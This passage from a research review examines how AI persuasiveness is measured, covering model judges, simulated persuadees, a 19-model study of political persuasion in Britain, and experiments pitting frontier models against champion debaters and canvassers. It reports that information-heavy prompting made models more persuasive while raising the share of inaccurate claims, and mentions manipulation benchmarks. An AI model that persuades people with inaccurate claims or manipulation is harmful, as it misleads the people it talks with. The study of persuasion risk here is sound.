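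These low scores don't necessarily mean that models are worse judges than people. A reply may fail because the poster was in a bad mood or had stopped reading, and a human stranger might predict that no better than a model. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) also reports a more favorable result from the same kind of forum data. Its model judge scored replies instead of making yes-or-no decisions, and the scores separated successful replies from unsuccessful ones well. A judge can rank replies usefully even if it predicts a changed view far too often or too rarely. Chen and colleagues found that GLM-4.7 rejected many replies that had worked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many that had not.

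### Length, order and style

Both model judges and people can be influenced by things other than the quality of an argument, such as its length. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, models favored longer responses by 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for human judges. Length was also the strongest predictor of success with both the models and the Reddit posters in Chen and colleagues' data. If the aim is to predict people's reactions, a preference for length is therefore not always an error. It becomes a problem when the model judge's preference is stronger than people's, or when a persuader learns to add words to raise its score.

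*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested models on a different task, analyzing the arguments within a debate. It found that models with basic instructions did best on short arguments. Giving them examples or having them reason step by step reduced this difference. Performance also varied with an argument's place in the debate.

The order of speakers affects human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues found the opposite with a model judge, an advantage for the second speaker. The human result also makes it less certain that speaking second helped Natarajan against Project Debater.

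Alternating which side speaks first does not remove a judge's bias toward its own style. In de Wynter and Yuan's experiment, GPT-4o named the second player the winner in 55% of the debates, while the annotators did so in 37%. The second player was usually a model, so GPT-4o may have favored either machine-written text or the second position.

Adding more model judges may not help. In their later experiments on factual questions, Carro and colleagues tried groups of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but no method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy. Voting removes errors that differ from judge to judge, as in PERSUASIO's crowd ranking, but not errors that the judges share.

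A model judge can reasonably replace human raters for ranking large numbers of texts if researchers have checked its judgments against people's on the same kind of text. It is also useful for comparing drafts or finding weak debates to review more closely. It can't measure attitude change, because it involves no people whose attitudes could change. Researchers still need human participants to estimate how many people a message would persuade or to support a claim that a model outperforms human experts.

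### Simulated persuadees

Another way to avoid recruiting people is to have a model play the person being persuaded and rate its agreement with a claim before and after the conversation. Some developers run such tests before releasing a model. The change in ratings is useful as a measure of attitude change only if the model playing the person responds to arguments as a person would.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested simulated persuadees with a deliberately bad persuader that repeated one sentence every turn, such as "This proposition is true", followed by the proposition. Ordinary model persuadees shifted 7.6 points more on a 100-point scale in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one example about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated persuadee's agreement from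 about 3 to 92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3.

The researchers also built a persuadee that tracked several related beliefs. It split each message into separate claims and used them to update the probability of each belief before writing a reply. This version moved 6.9 points less in response to repetition than to GPT-5. The researchers then compared the repeated sentence with five recent models as persuaders. It ranked second out of six with the ordinary persuadee and last with the new one. The choice of simulated persuadee can therefore change which persuader appears best.

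It is less clear that the new persuadee behaves like a person. GPT-5.4 rated its behavior 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary persuadee, but this is another model's judgment. Measured against people's final beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the new persuadee and 0.145 for the ordinary one, a difference Moore and colleagues consider too small to show which is better. They did not test the six persuaders on people, so neither ranking has been confirmed.

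Different automated tests also rank the same models differently. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on 15 models, using the same simulated persuadee and judge wherever a test needed one. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Random variation in the scores is unlikely to explain such a low figure.

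Refusals, which the researchers scored as zero, account for part of the disagreement. Models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the average agreement by about a quarter. The kind of task also seemed to matter. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with each other, and generally capable models mostly scored higher on them, while tests of manipulation didn't agree with those tests or with each other. A high score for persuading a simulated person to give up money is therefore little evidence that the same model would be good at changing people's minds about immigration, even setting aside the differences between simulated and real people.

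## Nineteen models compared on political issues

Automated tests often disagree about which model is the most persuasive, so researchers need human persuadees to compare models reliably. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report what was, to their knowledge, the largest such comparison at the time. In three experiments, British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models. The researchers wanted to know whether greater size, extra training, different instructions, or information about the persuadee makes a model more persuasive.

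### Participants, issues and random assignment

The three experiments ran on Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. The total is 76,977, which the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives as nearly 77,000. Many people took part more than once, so this total includes repeat participants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports 42,357 different people.

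Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked with a model and then rated their agreement again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured each model's effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The first round of conversations covered ten positions from YouGov polls. The researchers chose positions with moderate public support so that ratings could rise or fall. All later conversations drew on 697 positions, some based on topics from YouGov's website and others written by GPT-4o, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Using so many positions limited the influence of any single one on the results.

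The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model, and randomized which of eight persuasion strategies the model followed and whether it had personal information about the participant. In the second and third experiments, they also randomized whether the model had special help or training to persuade. This let them estimate the average effect of each factor from the same conversations.

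The three experiments tested 13, five and four models, with some models repeated, so none included all 19. Random assignment makes models comparable only within an experiment. However, one version of GPT-4o was tested in all three, and its effect was between 8.4 and 8.6 percentage points each time, so rough comparisons across experiments seem reasonable. The analysis of model size covers 17 models, presumably leaving out the two Llama models that the researchers trained further on persuasive conversations.

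### Model size

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Post-training then shapes how it answers people. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used in its pre-training. Companies often keep this number secret, so the figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are estimates from outside the companies.

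Companies post-train their models differently, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of model size. The researchers therefore gave a set of openly available models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. In the table, "uniform" marks these models, and "developer" marks those that kept their company's own post-training.

| Model (experiment) | Post-training | Computing power (10²¹ operations) | Effect in pp (95% interval) |
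|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B (1) | Uniform | 7.2 | 1.2 (0.0 to 2.5) |
| Qwen1.5-7B (1) | Uniform | 168 | 5.4 (4.5 to 6.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (1) | Uniform | 720 | 5.2 (4.2 to 6.3) |
| Qwen1.5-72B (1) | Uniform | 1,296 | 6.3 (5.1 to 7.4) |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat (1) | Developer | 1,296 | 8.7 (7.6 to 9.8) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (1) | Uniform | 36,450 | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.3) |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (3) | Developer | about 38,100 | 8.6 (7.8 to 9.4) |
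| GPT-4o, March 2025 (3) | Developer | about 38,100 | 11.8 (11.0 to 12.6) |
| GPT-4.5 (3) | Developer | about 210,000 | 10.5 (9.7 to 11.4) |
| Grok-3 (3) | Developer | about 464,000 | 9.1 (7.9 to 10.2) |

Among the models with uniform post-training, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). For the first experiment, the fitted line is:

*effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(C)*

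Here *C* is computing power in the units of the table. For Llama 3.1 8B, *C* is 720 and its logarithm is 2.86, so the line predicts an effect of 5.7 points. The measured effect was 5.2. For Llama 3.1 405B, *C* is 36,450 and its logarithm is 4.56, so the line predicts 8.8 points. The measured effect was 8.7. The larger model used about 50 times as much computing power, which is 1.7 tenfold increases. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, the predicted gain is 3.1 points.

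Each further gain takes more computing power than the last. A tenfold increase adds 1.83 points, and adding another 1.83 takes a further tenfold increase. Doubling the computing power adds only about half a point. Large models may gain even less than this. The effect rose by about 3 points per tenfold increase from the smallest Qwen to the 7B version, but by only about 1.4 from there to the largest Llama. A fitted curve predicted the results slightly better than a straight line, but the difference was not significant.

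Across all 17 models, the slope is 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, the 10.6 points for the leading models of the time would rise to 12.2 with ten times the computing power and 13.8 with a hundred times. But among models with their developers' own post-training, the slope is only 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85), so the data for these models are compatible with either no benefit from size or a benefit as large as in the uniform group.

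Differences in post-training probably obscure the effect of size. The two versions of Qwen1.5-72B are the same size but differ by 2.4 points. The two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are also the same size as each other, differ by 3.2 points in the table and by 3.5 when all conditions of the third experiment are combined. Both models' gaps are at least as large as the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Grok-3 used roughly 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o but was less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o.

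Kobi Hackenburg had already led a study of 24 models, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), in which people read a single message and could not reply. The journal version's title mentions "diminishing returns" to model size, which is consistent with the later result because returns diminish in any logarithmic relationship. The later paper suggests that size may help more in conversation than in single messages. That is plausible, since a conversation also requires a model to follow and answer objections, but the two studies used different models. The later one included written messages from only two models, too few to compare the slopes directly.

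### Training a model to persuade

The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. Khan and colleagues had used a similar method in their debates about stories.

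They tested both methods on the small and large Llama models. Choosing among replies added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. Imitation added only 0.26 points, which was not significant. Imitation may have failed because a conversation can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's wording, such as an open-minded partner, and copying the wording doesn't reproduce them.

With the reward model, the small Llama's effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, about the same as the August version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford quotes Hackenburg as saying that small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match huge proprietary ones. But the imitation training, which changed the small model itself, barely helped. The improvement came from a scorer built on GPT-4o, so the whole system was not small. Repeating this cheaply would require a smaller scorer that works equally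 well and tens of thousands of conversations with recorded changes of opinion.

For models with their developers' own post-training, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average to an effect of 9.8. These models may have produced drafts too similar for the choice between them to matter much. The reward model also compared only drafts written under the same persuasion strategy, and the researchers expect that one able to switch between strategies would do better.

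### Instructions and personal information

The basic prompt instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Other prompts instructed it to tell stories, to show that other people agreed, to appeal to the moral values of the person it was persuading, or to use techniques from parliamentary debates. A "deep canvassing" prompt had the model draw out the person's views before arguing. Another prompt described all of these methods and let the model choose.

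The most effective prompt told the model to supply many facts and pieces of evidence. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, an increase of 27%. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points, while deep canvassing and appeals to moral values did significantly worse than giving no strategy. These two methods may still work when people use them. Deep canvassing, for example, depends on the other person feeling that someone is listening, and a model may be less convincing as a listener.

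Personal information added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. The researchers tried several methods, from giving the model the person's first rating and written explanation to training it with their age, party and other details, and none added more than one point. This evidence is much stronger than that from the GPT-4 debates, and it suggests a real but small benefit. It concerns only information supplied in advance, but any of the models could still adapt to what the persuadee wrote during the conversation.

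### Conversation or a single message

Some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, and its conversations moved people 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversations 3.6 more. The conversations were therefore about 50% more effective with both models. (The paper gives 41% for GPT-4o, but its own figures work out to 48%.)

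These gains may not all come from the back-and-forth, because a conversation also gives the persuadee more to read. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that in similar American conversations, the models typically wrote 600 to 760 words, three to four times the length of the messages. Comparing conversations with written texts of the same length and number of claims would show how much the exchange itself contributes.

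### Checking 466,769 claims

Because the information prompt had succeeded, the researchers examined what the models had told people. GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim, 466,769 in all, from about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50.

Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. Their counts correlated with the model's at .87 and their accuracy ratings at .84, so the automated method ranked messages much as they did. These correlations could be high even if the model or the fact-checkers were consistently stricter. All 198 messages came from the August version of GPT-4o, so the check does not cover the models and prompts that produced the most claims.

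Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate, but the share was lower for some of the most persuasive combinations of model and prompt. With the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% with other prompts to 56% with the information prompt in the second experiment, and from 82% to 72% in the third.

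With the information prompt, the March GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation on average, roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, perhaps eight accurate and two inaccurate. The information prompt produced about twice as many accurate claims, but also several times as many inaccurate ones.

Training showed a similar pattern. The March GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the two Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, but imitation training raised it by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. A model can therefore be persuasive without losing accuracy, though none of these methods clearly improved both.

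The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be, without using that conversation's outcome, and then measured the actual effect of the 500 with the highest predictions. The average effect in those 500 was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 over all conversations, and it was about 26 points among people who had started out opposed. The 500 conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

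### Do more claims cause more persuasion?

The evidence that claims matter is fairly strong. Across the eight prompts, those that produced more claims persuaded more, by 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38) per additional claim. Participants were randomly assigned to prompts, so this is not just a result of curious people asking for more facts and also being easier to persuade. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. Participants' own reports of how much they had learned gave similar results.

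But the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims. A model told to supply many facts may also write longer messages, sound more certain and include fewer pleasantries, any of which could make it more persuasive. With only eight prompts, the estimated correlation between claims and persuasion (.77) is also imprecise, with an interval from .09 to .99.

With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the average of 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Unless extra claims matter much more for these models than average, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better-chosen claims or clearer explanations.

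The researchers also tested whether inaccurate claims themselves persuade people by telling the large Llama to use invented information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (−0.73 points, not significant), which they take as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. The test was mild, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More convincingly, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

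A direct test of whether claims cause persuasion would vary the number of claims in messages of equal length and similar tone, and separately vary how many of the claims were true. If claims do cause persuasion, models have an advantage over people because they can produce many claims within seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested models against champion debaters, who are skilled at using evidence but limited by how fast they can type.

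### Newer models and unstable rankings

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which appeared in March 2026, compares seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 American participants. The experiments took place in August and November 2025, and both covered only two issues: a higher minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who took the model's side, so the effects are not comparable with points on the British agreement scale.

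Anthropic's Claude came first overall in both experiments, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models were in the middle, and xAI's Grok 4 was generally last. In the earlier British study, Grok-3 was also less persuasive than the March GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. That study included no Claude or Gemini models, so it can't be used to check the rest of the ranking.

The models' ranking in the second experiment depended on whether they received a plain instruction to persuade or an information prompt taken from Hackenburg and colleagues.

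| Model | Effect with plain prompt (pp) | Effect with information prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The margins of error are wide, at roughly 5 to 11 points either way, but the first experiment supports the finding that the information prompt can make a model less persuasive. It lowered the effect of GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, from 17.1 to 12.7 points, with margins of about 2 points. The information prompt had no advantage in either experiment when averaged over all models, so its success in the British study may depend on the models tested there.

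Another model rated the transcripts for ten persuasion techniques. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not shift people's views more, while those in which the model urged an action, such as calling a representative, shifted them the most. The researchers warn against treating these patterns as causal. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person already seems convinced, and it may argue harder because the person resists. The British analysis avoids this problem by comparing randomly assigned prompts instead of individual conversations, so it is better evidence about the effect of claims, though its results may not apply to every model.

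Refusals had lowered some models' scores in the automated tests but had little effect here. Claude declined to persuade in only one conversation, where it presented both sides instead. The positions were ordinary policy proposals, and the models might have refused more often if asked to defend a false or hateful claim.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In a paper, "GPT-4o" alone could refer to either of two versions more than 3 points apart. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5's claims were 56% accurate in one British experiment and 72% accurate in the next, a few weeks later, although both used the same set of political positions. This difference is as large as the drop in accuracy the prompt caused. OpenAI may have altered the model, or the web searches may have found different material.

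Many differences between leading models are too small to persist through such changes. In the third British experiment, the March GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 by 1.3 points, but GPT-4.5's effect had itself fallen by 0.9 points since the second experiment. In the minimum-wage half of the November experiment, Claude's effect was 16.7 points, GPT-5's 14.5, Gemini's 13.6 and Grok's 10.7, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Claude was clearly more persuasive than Grok, but the order of the top three could easily be different in a new sample.

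## Frontier models against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Leading models often differ by only a point or two, and their order can change from one experiment to the next. These changes matter less when comparing the models as a group with skilled people. Most earlier experiments could not make that comparison because their human persuaders were crowd workers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited champion debaters and professional canvassers. The version of 9 November 2026 covers four studies run between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three measured attitude change, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

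### Matching people in real time

The persuadees came from Prolific and earned about £12 an hour. They had to be online at the same time as the human persuaders, so the researchers opened the platform for a set four hours each day. The software randomly assigned each arriving persuadee to a model, a human persuader, or a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Persuadees did not know whether their partner was human. The researchers did not ask them to guess afterward, because most took part more than once and the question could have affected later conversations.

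A persuadee assigned to a human could start only when one was free, so people in the human groups waited longer and fewer of them got a partner. This could bias the comparison if the people who gave up were unusually easy or hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the unequal matching did not change who they analyzed and neither the matching nor the wait altered the models' advantage.

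Each conversation could run for up to ten turns, but the persuadee could leave after the second. It ended automatically if either side was inactive for four minutes. The typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The platform disabled copying and pasting to keep participants from using text from a chatbot. It also prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot.

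All persuaders argued for the same ten positions. These were that the UK should:

- return historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles
- abolish the two-child cap on benefits
- allow more immigrants
- keep the monarchy
- legalise physician-assisted suicide
- ban social media for under-16s
- back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up some territory
- punish peaceful protesters who block roads, rail or energy sites more severely
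- protect controversial speech at universities
- raise the state pension age

Each statement also named a drawback. The one on immigration, for example, included "even if it puts a strain on public services", so persuadees saw an objection from the start. The champion debaters had chosen the positions by voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively, which gave the human side a small advantage.

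The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All received the information-heavy prompt that had worked best in the comparison of nineteen models.

### From ratings to effects

Each persuadee's rating, before and after the conversation, was the average of her answers to three questions. The researchers estimated each group's effect with a regression, which in simplified form is:

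*after = a + b × before + issue + group + c × earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee + noise*

The group term is the result of interest and gives the average difference between people who met, for example, a debater and people in the control group, after adjusting for their first rating and their issue. The formula includes the issue because some positions are easier to argue than others. It also includes the number of previous conversations, because persuadees could return for sessions on other issues.

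The regression includes persuader and persuadee terms because the same people take part in more than one conversation. The 56 champion debaters held 1,030 conversations before any coaching, about 18 each. If the regression treated these as conversations with 1,030 different debaters, a few exceptionally persuasive ones could raise the group's average, and the margin of error would be too small. A separate term for each persuader avoids this. The persuadee term does the same for people who shift a lot, or hardly at all, in every conversation.

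Between 4% and 5% of matched persuadees left before giving their second rating. In the first two studies, fewer left the AI and control groups than the human groups, which could distort the results. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds, a worst-case check that removes the extra people from the group that kept more of them, in the way least favorable to the finding. The models were still more persuasive than the humans under this check.

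### Five groups of human persuaders

| Persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Effect in pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
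| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI | 6 models | – | Information-heavy prompt | about 13.9 |

Averaging the results of Studies 1 and 2 gives an effect of about 13.9 points for AI, while a regression that pools all three studies implies about 12.9. In the regression, AI is 8.2 points ahead of random laypeople, 5.9 ahead of canvassers, 5.6 ahead of tournament winners and 4.6 ahead of elite debaters. AI leads every group on either estimate. Both estimates are averages over models, of which Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best.

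The random laypeople worked on much the same terms as the crowd workers in earlier experiments, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth. To find better persuaders in the same population, the researchers held a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 crowd workers tried to persuade other participants. They invited roughly the top tenth to Study 1. This group outperformed random laypeople by 2.5 points in new conversations, so skill, and not only luck, must have accounted for much of their success in the tournament.

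The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. Someone half as persuasive as AI would get £7.50, and elite debaters averaged about £8.50. The four best persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Poor motivation therefore probably does not explain the humans' results. Fatigue probably doesn't either, because persuaders did not become less effective over a series of conversations.

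All the elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, 11 were continental champions, and the group had competed for an average of 8.9 years. They received no feedback on how persuasive they had been in their practice conversations.

The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did no better than the tournament winners, who were crowd workers. Their job is to raise money for charities, presumably by speaking to people, whereas the study had them type arguments about the pension age and the monarchy without any practice. Their 6.9 points therefore measure how well their experience carries over to a different task, and they may be much better at their usual work.

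AI's lead over elite debaters is just over half its lead over random laypeople, so experiments with ordinary crowd workers overstate the models' lead over experts.

AI led on each of the ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The researchers also divided the people being persuaded into 49 overlapping subgroups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and AI had a significant lead in 45 of them. Its lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4) and among those who initially agreed less (8.7 versus 3.7). The second difference may arise partly because people who already agree can't increase their agreement as much.

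### Whether any individual beat the AI

Because an average can hide a few exceptional people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two studies. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, since the 43 coached debaters each had one from before coaching and one from after. None exceeded the AI average, and the highest, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below it.

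To be cautious, the method moves each persuader's estimate toward the average of their group, and moves it further when the persuader has had fewer conversations. Otherwise, someone with ten conversations could look brilliant just because three of the people they met were open-minded. The adjustment would also lower the score of someone with a rare talent.

When the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI at the 5% level. If all the humans had been exactly as persuasive as AI, about 16 would have passed that test by chance, so these three are no evidence that anyone was better.

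The results also don't rule out that some individuals are more persuasive than AI. Random laypeople averaged only eight conversations each and coached debaters 25, too few to reliably identify someone slightly better than AI. The researchers estimate from the spread within each group that fewer than one new persuader in 1,000 would surpass AI. That estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution at its upper end, where there are very few people to test the assumption.

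### Coaching the debaters

Go and chess players have studied programs that beat them, and debaters might learn from a persuasive model in the same way. Forty-three of the elite debaters returned for Study 2 and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI, read its instructions and reread their own conversations from Study 1, marked with how much each persuadee's view had shifted. At any point in these conversations, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place.

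After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have produced a modest improvement or none.

Hackenburg and colleagues write that coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI, measured within each study, from 6.0 points in Study 1 to 4.1 in Study 2. The gap shrank by 1.9 points but the debaters gained only about 1.0, so part of the narrowing must come from a lower result for the AI in Study 2. All the returning debaters were coached, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of further practice.

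Eight hours is also a short time to change habits formed over nine years of competition. Longer training might have helped more, but it would not have let the debaters write as fast as a model.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In Study 1, the models' replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second. Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, including time to read and think. At that pace of 34 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take almost nine minutes, well over half of a typical conversation.

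The researchers call this rate of producing text "throughput", and they tested its importance by limiting the AI. In Study 2, some persuadees talked with a constrained AI that took an average of 92 seconds to reply, with a target average of 51 words per reply.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day with this formula:

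*new target = (debater average − p × model's average so far) / (1 − p)*

*p* is the share of the planned conversations already complete. Suppose the debater average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average to 51. The method matches the average length, but individual messages can still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

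| Persuaders | Words per reply | Time per reply | Turns | Claims per conversation | Effect in pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | under 1 second | 6.5 | about 37 | about 13.9 |
| Constrained AI | 51 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Coached debaters | about 61 | – | 4.7 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | – | about 3 | 8.3 |

The figures for the debaters' claims and the length of the coached debaters' messages are derived from the increases that Hackenburg and colleagues report after coaching. The constrained AI's effect is derived from its comparisons with the other groups.

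The limits made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive (2.8 to 5.5). It then tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). This interval excludes an advantage as large as the 4.1 points that the AI had over the same people without the limits.

The constrained AI and the coached debaters, who tied, wrote similar amounts per conversation. The AI's messages were shorter, but its conversations had more turns. Multiplying words per message by turns gives roughly 330 words per conversation for the constrained AI and 290 for the coached debaters, compared with about 1,900 for the AI without limits.

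Since the researchers changed length and speed together, the result does not show how much each contributed. Separating them would take two more versions of the AI, one that writes long replies slowly and one that writes short replies immediately. Length seems likely to matter more, because longer replies can give persuadees more arguments, while getting a reply sooner adds little. Slow replies could still make the AI less persuasive if people lose interest while waiting. The delay does not seem to have made people leave early, since conversations with the constrained AI had almost as many turns as those with the unconstrained one.

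The limits may also have changed what persuadees believed about their partner. They rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more humanlike, which is unsurprising because the unconstrained AI replied instantly with 300 words. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought their partner was an AI. Some of the 4.2-point difference could therefore come from persuadees being more likely to think the constrained AI was human. The study did not ask them what they thought they were talking to, so this can't be checked directly.

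### Claims as an explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage mainly to how much information it delivered. They counted and checked claims automatically, much as in the comparison of nineteen models. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12.

In Studies 1 and 2, the human groups and AI conditions that made more claims on average had larger average persuasive effects. The relationship is logarithmic, with each doubling of the number of claims going with about the same gain, and it accounts for 89% of the variation in effects among the 13 group and condition averages (*R*² = 0.89).

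The persuadees' ratings of their partners fit this account. Under the limits, the AI's ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Its ratings for how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 to 7 points.

A high *R*² for group averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging removes the differences between individuals. The number of claims can explain 89% of the variation in group averages and still be almost useless for predicting how far any one person moves. Suppose one group of persuaders makes 5 claims per conversation and moves people 8 points on average, while another makes 20 and moves them 12. The two averages lie exactly on a line, even though some people in each group may move 40 points and others may move the wrong way.

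A more serious problem is that nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, which was also true in the comparison of nineteen models. The unconstrained AI also wrote far more words than the debaters, wrote faster, and probably made fewer typing errors. Any feature that increases from laypeople to debaters to AI would fit the averages about as well as the number of claims does.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the relationship also holds among the human groups alone, again with an *R*² of 0.89. However, the first two studies have only four human groups, and with four points, unrelated numbers would correlate this strongly about 6% of the time.

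They also estimated whether humans and AI would still differ if they made the same number of claims. Humans were 0.9 points behind (95% interval −3.0 to 1.1) when they excluded the constrained AI from the analysis, and 1.4 points ahead (−0.1 to 3.0) when they included it. Neither difference is significant, as one would expect if the number of claims accounted for most of AI's lead. But debaters made three to five claims and the unconstrained AI made 37, so the first estimate compares groups that hardly overlap and depends on the logarithmic curve being right in the range between them. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty in the quiz experiment when they tried to separate the effect of long messages from the effects of Claude's other traits.

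Comparing the constrained AI with the coached debaters is a more direct test of whether the number of claims explains persuasion, and the results fit that explanation poorly. The AI scored 4.2 points higher when it made 37 claims than when it made 12. On the same curve, the constrained AI's 12 claims should have put it 3 to 4 points ahead of debaters who made fewer than five. It was level with them, and the interval excludes a lead of more than 1.6 points. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or part of the persuasion came from something other than checkable facts. The total amount of text fits the tie better, since the two groups wrote about the same amount.

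The coaching result is inconclusive. If claims had the same effect for everyone, making 54% more of them should have raised the debaters' effect by about 1.6 points. The measured gain of 1.0 points is consistent with both that increase and no gain.

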